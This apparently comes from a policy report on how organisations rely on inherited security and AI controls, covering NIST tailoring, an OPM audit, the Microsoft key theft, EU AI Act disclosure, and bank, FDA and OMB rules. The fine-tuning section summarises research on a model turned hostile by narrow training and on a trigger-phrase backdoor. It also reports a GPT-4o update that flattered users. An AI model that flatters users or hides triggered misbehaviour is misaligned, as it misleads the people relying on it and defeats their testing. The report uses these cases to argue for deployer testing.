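When NIST abolished the NFO category, it also published a fuller account of its tailoring, a spreadsheet called the CUI overlay. The overlay covers every control in the moderate baseline, including those that NIST left out, and gives each part of a control its own row. The columns list the original wording, a code for the decision, the matching requirement in SP 800-171, if there is one, and a description of any change to the wording. Watkins reproduces the first part of the overlay.

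The row for limiting failed logons, for instance, has the code "CUI", which means the control directly protects the confidentiality of this information, so NIST kept it. The row for appointing managers of user accounts has the code "NCO", for controls with no direct connection to confidentiality, and a dash where the requirement would be. Other codes mark controls that are mainly the federal government's job (FED), controls whose purpose other related controls already serve (ORC), and two families of controls that don't belong to the moderate baseline (NA).

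This is a big improvement on an appendix of controls that everyone is assumed to have already. None of the codes marks a control as assumed. A contractor can trace any part of the baseline to a requirement or to the reason NIST left it out, and can sort the spreadsheet to see everything NIST left out for the same reason.

A code still explains little about why a control was removed. One part of AC-2, the control on managing accounts, calls for a process to change a shared account's password when someone leaves the group that uses it. NIST codes this part as NCO without comment. That is surprising, because a former colleague who still knows the password can still read the files. Another requirement may well cover this risk, but then ORC would have been the natural code. A sentence of explanation would settle the matter, though even without one a reader can quickly find the decision and challenge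 it.

The overlay also records only NIST's decisions, so each contractor still has to document its own, and contractors already complain about the paperwork. In the letter from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, one member describes writing up a single safeguard in the security plan, the policies, the procedures, the configuration records and several other places. Whenever a supplier renames a setting, someone has to correct every copy. The association's members have an interest in lighter rules, but the complaint is believable, and copies that people must update by hand will become inconsistent. This is a reason to keep a single record of each safeguard rather than to stop keeping records.

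### A similar record for an AI profile

The writers of an AI profile could borrow most of this approach. They would start from a full list, such as a control baseline or every outcome in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and account for each item, including those they left out. If a profile contains only the selected items, a hospital can't tell whether the writers rejected a missing safeguard, forgot it or thought it too obvious to mention.

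NIST's codes would need some translation:

| Code in the CUI overlay | Meaning for AI | What the writers should add |
|---|---|---|
| CUI | The profile requires it | Any value the sector has set, such as how often to test |
| NCO | Outside the profile's purpose, as bias would be in a profile about security | Where to find guidance on it |
| FED | Mainly the developer's job | What the developer must show its customers |
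| ORC | Another control has the same effect | The name of that control |
| NA | Does not apply to this kind of system | The fact that makes it irrelevant |

The code that marks a control as someone else's responsibility needs the most care. When NIST leaves a control to the federal government, it relies on agencies that have to follow its rules. A hospital that leaves a control to an AI developer has no such assurance. If the profile's writers merely expect developers to do the work, they recreate the NFO category under another name. The record should therefore identify who is responsible and what evidence they provide.

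AI systems also change faster than most of the systems in these audits. Removing a control can be sound for one version of a model but wrong for the next, for example if a chatbot that could only answer questions gains the ability to send emails. Each entry should therefore record a date, the version it applies to and the changes that would reopen the decision.

Starting from a sector profile, the school in the earlier example could record its decision not to review its pupils' questions itself like this:

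| Entry | What the school would write |
|---|---|
| Starting point | AU-6, audit record review, from the August 2025 edition of NIST's catalogue |
| Part of the control | Looking through pupils' questions and the tutor's answers for signs of harm |
| Decision | The school will not do this |
| Reason | The supplier runs the tutor and holds the records, and the school has no security staff |
| Who does it instead | The supplier, under a named clause of the contract |
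| Evidence | A monthly report of what the supplier reviewed and found |
| Testing | Once a term, a teacher types in an agreed test message and checks that the supplier raises it |
| Approval | The head teacher, with the date |
| When to look again | A new supplier, a new version of the model, or a new feature such as web access |

The body that writes the profile could fill in most of this in advance, leaving each school to add only the names, dates and contract clause. The evidence and testing rows provide a check that the NFO appendix and OPM's plan lacked, because nobody can complete them with an assumption. If the supplier has never agreed to read the records, the school will find out when it asks for the first report.

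## Whether deployers can rely on controls they inherit

A school that relies on a supplier to monitor its AI tutor inherits that control, along with many others it doesn't document. The developer chose the training data, trained the model to refuse certain requests, runs filters on its own servers, looks for misuse and decides when to release updates. Hospitals and banks that use the same model rely on the same work.

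NIST's rules for inherited controls depend on the provider sharing current test results, because an authorising official can't judge the protection without them. US agencies and cloud customers have had trouble getting such evidence.

### Shared controls at the Office of Personnel Management

OPM, the agency that auditors criticised in 2017 over its main network, listed 94 controls as operated centrally for all its systems, including security policies, staff training and the physical protection of its data centres. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Information Technology Security Controls* (2020) tested 56 of them and found that 29 were not fully satisfied. OPM had partly implemented 18 of these and failed on the other 11. The faults covered 16 of the 18 control families, with the most in personnel security (six) and physical protection (five).

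The auditors picked the 56 controls by judgement, so the 52% failure rate may not hold for the other 38. They also had no time to visit two of the three data centres.

OPM already knew about many weaknesses, because an independent assessment in 2017 had found 33 of the shared controls deficient. OPM should have added these controls to its list of planned repairs and told the people responsible for the systems that relied on them, but the auditors found that it had done neither. Officials said that records of any such messages "could not be found".

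The paperwork from 2017 also disagreed about how much risk remained:

| Document | Deficient controls with a stated remaining risk | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One risk assessment | 14 | 10 high, 4 low |
| Another risk assessment, dated the same day | 1 | 1 low |
| Security assessment report | 8 | 1 moderate, 7 low |

An official who had received only the last document would have concluded that none of the shared controls left a high risk.

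OPM instructed each system's security officer to leave shared controls out of the system's own assessment. This is normal and sensible, since a training programme shared by many systems doesn't need to be tested separately for each one. But the authorising officials assumed that somebody was testing the shared controls and would report any problems. A shared control could fail to work even when a system's plan correctly listed it as inherited and the system's own assessment was faultless.

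OPM rejected the recommendation to document who governs the shared controls, saying that its policies, authorisation guide and compliance-tracking software already covered this. The auditors replied that these documents dealt with individual controls or systems, and that none identified who was in charge of the whole collection. OPM also said that the conflicting documents recorded an assessment that had evolved over time, but two of the risk assessments had the same date, which makes that explanation hard to believe.

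OPM agreed to commission a new independent assessment, planned for the 2021 fiscal year, and to share the results with system owners and authorising officials through its tracking software. It disputed some of the 29 findings, saying the auditors had not fully explained them. The auditors replied that they had sent OPM their results four times and given their reasons in a spreadsheet.

OPM may well have fixed these problems since 2020. But they arose even though the provider and the users of the controls worked for the same agency, under rules that required them to share results, whereas a hospital and an AI developer usually have only a contract between them.

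### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email held on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

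When someone logs on to a service like this, the provider issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. Anyone who steals the key can therefore forge passes. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and several weaknesses made it far more useful than it should have been:

1. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It changed its consumer keys by hand, then stopped changing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old.
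2. The key was for consumer accounts and should not have opened work accounts. Microsoft had started listing both kinds of key in one place, but had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell them apart.
3. Microsoft's system accepted tokens that Microsoft had never issued. Google, by contrast, records many of the tokens it issues and checks against the record.

Together these gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. They used it to break into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

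All these weaknesses were in Microsoft's own systems, so a customer with perfect passwords and well-trained staff was as exposed as a careless one. Government approval of the service would also have given customers little assurance, because the board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound management of keys and tokens.

### Which customers could see the intrusion

The State Department noticed the break-in before Microsoft did. The department paid for a premium licence that included a log of each time a person or application opened an item in a mailbox. Its analysts had written a rule that raised an alert when an unfamiliar application opened one. The rule had given false alarms before, but on 16 June they investigated and called Microsoft.

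According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, few if any of the other victims had bought this log. Buying it would not have been enough on its own. State's analysts also had three years' experience of investigating unusual access to mailboxes, and smaller organisations would struggle to analyse so much data.

Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim, and switched on the better logging. The new logs covered only activity from then on, and Microsoft had not collected the earlier records because Commerce had not had the licence for them. Microsoft first dated the theft of Commerce's data to 21 June, but logs it supplied later showed that the hackers had had access since at least 6 June. British investigators couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims also lacked the logs.

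Microsoft's records had gaps, and it could not establish how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation: a crashed program had left the key in a file, which the hackers reached through an engineer's account. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file. It told the board this in November but did not correct the public statement until 12 March 2024. For six months, customers deciding whether to trust the service could reasonably believe that Microsoft had found the flaw and fixed it.

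### What changed afterwards

The board made 25 recommendations. It wanted cloud companies to change keys automatically and often, limit how many customers a single key can affect, and give customers security logs at no extra charge, kept for at least six months by default. It also wanted them to correct false statements promptly and to disclose flaws even when customers don't need to act. It proposed that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, check each year which practices the main companies followed and publish the results.

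Logging improved first. In February 2024, Microsoft extended the logs to all federal agencies that used its auditing product (The Hacker News, 2024). CISA said that this applied regardless of licence, and that Microsoft would keep the logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Microsoft also promised its other standard auditing customers the email-access log and more than 30 other types of record. Microsoft did not make logging free for every business, and premium customers still get more, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses the company. Two types of record that Microsoft describes as critical, covering searches of mailboxes and shared files, are off until the customer enables them.

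Microsoft also moved its signing keys into specialised hardware and now changes them automatically, according to *Securing our future* (2025). One standard piece of software now checks 90% of the tokens for Microsoft's own applications, which should make mix-ups between consumer and work keys less likely. Microsoft's security programme had 28 objectives in April 2025. By July 2026, three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress (*July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026)).

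These are the company's own figures, and outside pressure has eased. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that the Trump administration removed every member of the review board. Uren (2026), in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*, argues that the company took security seriously only while the government was pushing it, and that its choice of a new security chief in February 2026 suggests a return to selling security products. The evidence is mostly the wording of the chief executive's announcement, which is a weak guide to what the engineers are doing. But customers have no independent review to show whether Uren is right.

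### What the EU requires developers to disclose

Customers of AI developers have the same problem finding out what they have inherited. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build products on them, which the Act calls downstream providers. For models already on sale by then, developers have until August 2027. The documents must give a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and an annex to the Act lists the minimum contents.

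| What a product builder might ask | Does the annex require it? |
|---|---|
| Which tasks is the model meant for, and which uses does the developer forbid? | Yes |
| What can go in and come out, and how much at once? | Yes |
| What kinds of data did the developer train it on, and where did they come from? | Yes, where applicable |
| How often does it give unsafe answers? | Not specifically, though the documents must explain its limitations |
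| What misuse has the developer's monitoring found? | No |
| When will the model next change? | No, but the developer must keep the documents up to date |

Developers that signed the EU's code of practice also promise to answer reasonable requests for more information, normally within 14 days. This is the closest thing here to a right to evidence, but it covers only what companies building on the model need to understand it and meet their own legal duties.

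The hospital may get none of this directly. If it buys a finished drug assistant from a software company, that company is the downstream provider and receives the documents. The Act gives deployers of high-risk systems a right to instructions for use, but those rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to regulators, but not to customers.

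### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers were least open about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Information about use and its effects matters most to a deployer that relies on the developer's monitoring.

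The transparency score of Meta, whose models many organisations download and run themselves, fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Part of the general fall in scores may be due to the 2025 edition, which was the first to change the questions and added some on monitoring and data use. Comparing companies within the same year is therefore safer than comparing scores across years.

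Developers that sell mainly to businesses disclose more about how they built their models. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four developers of this kind scored about five times as many points on these questions, on average, as the other nine. This may be because their customers ask for the information, but four companies are too few to be sure.

A model with a low score may still be safe, and a large bank may learn things under a confidentiality agreement that the index doesn't count. Companies can publish confident explanations that turn out to be wrong, as Microsoft did, so a high score doesn't mean that the information is right. The scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* lists OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 among the models covered, and there does not appear to be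 a 2026 edition as of early December.

### When the model changes after testing

Documents describe a model at one moment, and the developer can change the model the next day. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its usual test results had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

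If the hospital's assistant had changed in this way, a doctor who suggested a doubtful dose might have got agreement instead of a warning, and the hospital's earlier tests would not have revealed the problem. Business customers can often choose a version of a model that stays fixed, but only until the developer retires it. Staying on an old version also means missing fixes, as Gray Swan's figures on cheating by successive Claude models suggest.

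Deployers and product builders can also change a model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a course, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

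The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular phrase appeared in the question. A customer who tested that version without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Although no hospital would deliberately train its assistant on flawed code, the experiment is good evidence that narrow training can change behaviour in unrelated areas. A deployer that fine-tunes a model for discharge letters should therefore test it on other tasks too. Li and colleagues' tests also support this, since one medical model was far less safe than the general-purpose model it came from.

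EU law leaves a gap here. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples uses far less. The original developer's documents then no longer describe the model the hospital is using, and nobody has to write new ones.

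### Why central controls may still be better

Despite these failures, deployers still have reason to rely on shared controls. NIST observes that a shared control is often more standardised, stable and secure than the same control set up separately on many systems. The Exchange intrusion partly supports this. However good a customer's own logs were, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims and cancel the stolen key. Cancelling it closed that route into every customer's mail at once.

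The main drawback is that central failures affect everyone together. Take 50 hospitals that each run their own filter, with a 10% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, five will fail. If one developer runs a better filter for all of them, with a 2% chance of failure, the average falls to one:

- separate filters: 50 × 0.10 = 5 hospitals a year
- shared filter: 50 × 0.02 = 1 hospital a year

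But that average comes from having no failures in most years and, about once in 50 years, a failure at all 50 hospitals on the same day. Patients can't go to a nearby hospital instead if it has the same fault. If each hospital also kept its own simple check that caught 80% of such failures, about ten hospitals would be affected instead of 50. So it is usually better to inherit the control and keep a modest local check, such as having a pharmacist review unusual doses.

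### Conditions for relying on an inherited control

The two cases suggest four conditions. OPM and Microsoft each met some of them, which wasn't enough.

| Condition | OPM's shared controls | Microsoft's signing key | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Nobody clearly in charge of the collection | Microsoft clearly responsible | A named contact at the developer, and someone at the hospital to receive reports |
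| Independent testing | Done in 2017, with 33 faults found | Federal rules weak on keys and tokens | Outside test results for the version it uses |
| Notice of defects and changes | No sign that anyone told the systems' owners | Wrong explanation left up for six months | Warning before updates, and prompt news of faults |
| A right to evidence | Results did not reach authorising officials | Earlier logs only for premium customers | Usage records from the first day, at no extra charge |

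Developers should tell deployers about faults even after fixing them. Cloud companies often don't disclose a flaw if customers have no patch to install. The Cyber Safety Review Board objected that this leaves customers unable to judge the risk of relying on the service. If a hospital learns that a filter failed for a week in March, it can check the answers its doctors received that week, provided it has the records.

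Testing has to continue after the purchase. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) concludes that security foundations last only when they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited". The hospital could keep a fixed set of questions and run them after every update. Even 20 dangerous queries would reveal a change as large as the medical model's, because at its rate of 61%, about 12 of the answers would be unsafe. Small changes are much harder to detect. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 queries, the hospital can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.2%, it would need about 1,500 queries with no unsafe answers, and somebody qualified would have to check each answer. Hospitals could reasonably share that work or pay an independent laboratory to do it.

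A large hospital group may be able to negotiate all four conditions, but a single school probably can't. Under NIST's catalogue, as quoted by the OPM Office of the Inspector General, the owner of a system with a weak inherited control should consider whether to accept the risk or tailor its own controls further. If the developer won't promise notice of updates, for example, the hospital could limit the assistant to looking up entries in its own drug list and have a pharmacist confirm every dose. That would take more staff time, but an unannounced update could then do much less harm.

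## Whether sector rules reach models with no single purpose

A single school is unlikely to get usage records or notice of updates from a large AI developer. A regulator could demand both for every school, provided its rules cover the model. Most sector rules apply to a type of product, such as a medical device, or to a stated use, such as deciding who gets a loan. But a general-purpose model may have no stated use until someone types a question.

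US guidance for banks, US law on medical devices, the White House's instructions to federal agencies and the EU's AI Act each treat models with no single purpose differently, and each leaves a gap.

### What the 2026 guidance for banks covers

Banks use mathematical models to estimate things like the chance that a borrower will default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks relied on models that badly underestimated the chance of many losses at once. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces US regulators' 2011 guidance to those failures.

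On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. Under the new guidance, a bank first judges a model's importance by its purpose and how much of the bank's business depends on it, then tests important models more rigorously. The bank checks that the model's design is sound, compares its predictions with what happened, and keeps monitoring it. People with enough expertise and independence to object should review the work.

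Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, and 6% do. The bank can see the error, look for the cause and correct the model. A chatbot that explains loan terms to customers produces no figure to compare with the outcome, so the bank has to check it some other way.

The guidance defines a model as a complex method that applies "statistical, economic, or financial theories" to produce quantitative estimates. A chatbot's explanation arguably falls outside this definition, and the agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. Other kinds of AI are covered.

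Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the old and new versions:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Generative and agentic AI | Not addressed, as the guidance predates generative AI | Excluded |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Models bought from a supplier | Get evidence of how the supplier developed the model, validate it independently, and plan for disruption | Understand the model, monitor it and check its results, with no explicit call for a contingency plan |
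| Size of bank | No threshold from the Fed or the OCC | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
| Departing from the guidance | Consequences unclear | No criticism from supervisors for this alone |

Because of the exclusion, the guidance can cover one tool but not another that does much the same job. Suppose a large bank has a statistical model that estimates an applicant's chance of default, and a general-purpose model that reads the applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. Either can lead the bank to refuse the loan, but the guidance covers only the statistical model. If the general-purpose model instead supplies data to the statistical model, the guidance applies to it indirectly, because the bank should check the quality of the statistical model's inputs.

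General-purpose models also fit the approach poorly. According to the Federal Reserve, sound development generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis. New uses of a credit model are rare and have to be planned, whereas employees can find new uses for a general assistant in the course of ordinary work.

### Why the agencies left generative AI out

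The agencies' stated reason is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". In a May speech, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that supervisors had expanded the scope of the old guidance over time (Federal Reserve, 2026). She also questioned whether supervisory guidance was fit for the future and asked which parts of model risk management should apply to AI.

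As Sullivan & Cromwell notes, the excluded tools are still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. Under one footnote in the guidance, banks should use their own risk management and governance to decide on controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Under another, the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

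A blog post from FINOS, an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, lists other laws that apply, including fair-lending law, the credit-reporting rules on refusals and New York's cybersecurity regulation. A bank that turns down an applicant on a chatbot's recommendation therefore still has to obey discrimination law. But FINOS argues that the bank no longer has a single framework under which to defend the tool.

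Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. The American Banker piece argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models but wrong to leave nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI, and the bank will have to work out its own answer. A second American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, sees the exclusion more favorably, as a response to technology that is changing too fast for a fixed framework.

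The agencies' reason is convincing for detailed testing rules. A yearly review, for instance, would make little sense for a model that its developer updates every month. The reason is less convincing for basic duties, such as keeping a list of AI tools and naming someone responsible for each. These duties don't depend on how the technology works, and a bank could have followed them in April as easily as now.

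### What followed for banks

In April the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Such a request would gather evidence for rules without imposing any. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued it.

*US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (Financial Express, 2026), a Reuters story from June, reports that the OCC and the Fed were nonetheless asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening. They also asked about suppliers, subcontractors and "kill switches". The story's anonymous sources said regulators were trying to learn what banks were doing and were not yet prescribing anything. By October, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability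 Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026), the questions also covered Chinese-developed technology and whether banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

State regulators moved towards written guidance sooner. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use. That month, a group of state attorneys general also asked Congress to address AI's threat to the financial system. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this request with the federal agencies' choice to leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

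The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with its framework for examiners, which it describes as more applicable to generative and agentic AI. The framework has sixteen components, from privacy and testing to internal audit. Examiners are to consider what could go wrong in each use, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

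This suits a general-purpose model much better than a definition based on quantitative estimates, because the bank can rate each use of the model separately and raise the rating if staff begin to rely on it more heavily. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might write down before it deploys a system:

- what the system is for, and what it is not for
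- who or what may use it
- which data and other systems it can reach
- which actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it

The framework also distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. In one, a person approves each output before the bank uses it. In the other, a person watches the system and can step in. The second is cheaper for a chatbot that handles thousands of conversations a day, but it works only if the person can intervene in time.

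The framework is optional for banks. Morrison Foerster note that it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations, and their summary almost always uses "may" or "could". The framework is written for OCC examiners, so it does not bind the Fed or the FDIC. A bank can therefore face detailed questions about its AI without knowing which answers would count as unsafe. The OCC considers the document unfinished and plans to update it regularly.

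### Reaching the developer through the bank

None of these documents puts duties on the developer. The agencies come closest in their guidance on third parties, the outside companies that banks rely on. In September 2026 the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed replacing their 2023 guidance. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. If a developer's update caused a lending chatbot to discriminate, the bank would probably be liable.

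Liability gives banks a reason to demand evidence from developers, but the proposal would also make it easier for banks to do without that evidence. If a newer technology company does not allow site visits or cannot share some of the information a bank wants, the bank could decide that other factors make up for this, and examiners would give weight to the bank's "reasonable judgment". Banks would no longer be expected to keep an inventory of all their third-party relationships, though the proposal calls an inventory potentially useful.

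The proposal's suggestion that banks manage these risks together, through a consortium or a standards body, could help considerably. Banks could share the cost of tests, and a consortium could ask the developer for records that no small bank would get alone. It would also have more bargaining power over contracts, which cap a supplier's liability at twelve months of fees, according to the American Banker piece.

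The proposal fits some AI failures badly because it defines a higher-risk relationship largely by the harm that would follow if the relationship were disrupted. A model that goes offline clearly disrupts the relationship, but one that keeps running and gives bad advice may not.

The final guidance may differ from the draft. The agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December (Newsroom America, *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*, 2026). Like SR 26-2, the final guidance will be non-binding.

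### The intended-use test for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under federal law, a product is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer this intention from the product's labels, advertising and design, and from how the company sells it. An ordinary camera can therefore become a medical device if a company sells it for detecting skin cancer.

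Under this test, the FDA does not have to approve every notebook, search engine and spreadsheet that a doctor might use. But a chatbot can also give medical advice without counting as a device, as long as its developer offers it for general use. OpenAI came close to offering a medical device in January 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. The company stated that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement counts in the company's favour, but the FDA can weigh it against other evidence.

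Some software for doctors is exempt even though its purpose is medical. Congress created the exemption in 2016 for decision support that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
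4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The hospital's drug assistant could qualify if it showed doctors the guideline and the patient's details behind each suggested dose. A version for patients would fail the third condition. The assistant would probably fail the first condition if a doctor could upload a scan and ask what it showed.

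The fourth condition is hard for a language model to meet, because the model can write a plausible justification that has little to do with how it produced the answer. A doctor could check a guideline the model cites, but not the model's reasoning. The condition is also hard to meet in emergencies because, as the FDA said in 2022 guidance, a professional making an urgent decision may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation.

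The FDA relaxed its position when it revised that guidance in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options was likely to count as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible for a drug assistant, since listing three doses when only one is right could cause the mistake the assistant is meant to prevent. But it leaves the software's maker largely to judge what is clinically appropriate.

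### Chatbots that behave like devices

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman and colleagues (2025) tested whether general chatbots avoid giving the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates. They gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria, then asked about clinical situations involving preventive care or emergencies. They classified each answer by whether it resembled regulated decision support.

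The models generally kept within the criteria on prevention but readily gave device-like advice on emergencies, some of it suitable for a trained clinician but not a bystander. They also gave device-like answers when the researchers posed as a desperate junior doctor. Instructing the models to stay within the rules, which is roughly what a developer's terms or a hospital's system settings do, therefore did not reliably make them comply.

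Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The study also doesn't show that the advice was harmful, and a specific answer may be what someone needs while waiting for an ambulance. But it does show that a chatbot's output can look like a regulated product's even when its developer claims no medical purpose. The intended-use test wasn't designed to catch this, because a traditional device's medical speciality doesn't change when its user asks a different question.

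The FDA could close part of the gap itself by withdrawing its relaxed enforcement policy and explaining when connecting medical records, advertising to patients or tuning a model on clinical cases amounts to a medical purpose. It could not treat every general-purpose model as a device, because the legal definition of a device depends on intended use and only Congress can change that definition.

### High-impact uses in federal agencies

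The US government's rules for its own agencies' use of AI depend on what an agency uses the AI for, largely regardless of how the developer describes the product. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set these rules in memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. A use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum also lists types of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as deciding claims for important benefits.

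An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The agency must also provide human oversight and ways for people to appeal and for users and the public to comment. The memorandum gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and required them to stop using systems that did not comply.

The agency makes most of these decisions itself. Its chief AI officer, a senior official in charge of its AI policy, can conclude that a listed use is not high-impact. The officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular system, but only with a written assessment showing that the practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must track its waivers, review them every year, report them to OMB and publish a summary. Small, short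 pilots can also be exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

These requirements resemble NIST's rules on tailoring and have a similar weakness. An agency has a record of the waivers it grants, but not of uses that nobody identified as high-impact. For example, an agency might give all its staff a general assistant for drafting and summarising. An employee who handles disability claims might start asking it to summarise each applicant's medical file and then, on busy days, to give a recommendation. The employee would still sign every decision, but whether the assistant had become a "principal basis" for them would depend on how carefully the employee read the file, which the chief AI officer is unlikely to know.

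The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that eleven agencies listed 282 uses of generative AI in their 2024 inventories, up from 32 the year before. Those inventories predate the memorandum, so they don't show how many uses agencies would now classify as high-impact or how often they grant waivers. They also include only the uses that agencies know about.

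OMB chose this design to speed up AI adoption while concentrating safeguards on consequential decisions. OMB could fix the main weakness without new legislation, for instance by telling agencies to sample the questions staff ask their general assistants and to reclassify a tool when those questions change. The government also has more leverage over developers than a hospital does. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, covers contract terms such as whether the agency can monitor a system and whether it is told about new AI features.

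### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. It lists high-risk uses, as OMB does, but generally classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as the FDA does. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The system's intended purpose is the one given in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents.

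All three organisations in the running example could have a high-risk use. The Act's list includes judging people's creditworthiness, evaluating what pupils have learned, and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Separately from the list, AI that is a regulated medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. Some listed uses don't count as high-risk if they pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people.

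A general-purpose chatbot that its provider doesn't intend for any of these uses is not high-risk. The Act anticipates that someone may use it for one anyway, and shifts the responsibility:

1. A developer sells a general chatbot and doesn't present it as suitable for marking exams.
2. A school decides to have it mark exams that count towards pupils' final grades.
3. By changing the intended purpose, the school becomes the provider of a high-risk system.
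4. The school takes on the provider's duties, which include managing risks, writing technical documentation and showing that the system complies.
5. The original provider must cooperate and supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The last step matters most for general-purpose models. A developer that forbids high-risk uses in its terms no longer has to hand over the documentation the school needs. The school has then broken the terms and taken on duties it almost certainly can't meet. The law makes somebody responsible for every high-risk use, but that person may be a head teacher who has never heard of the Act.

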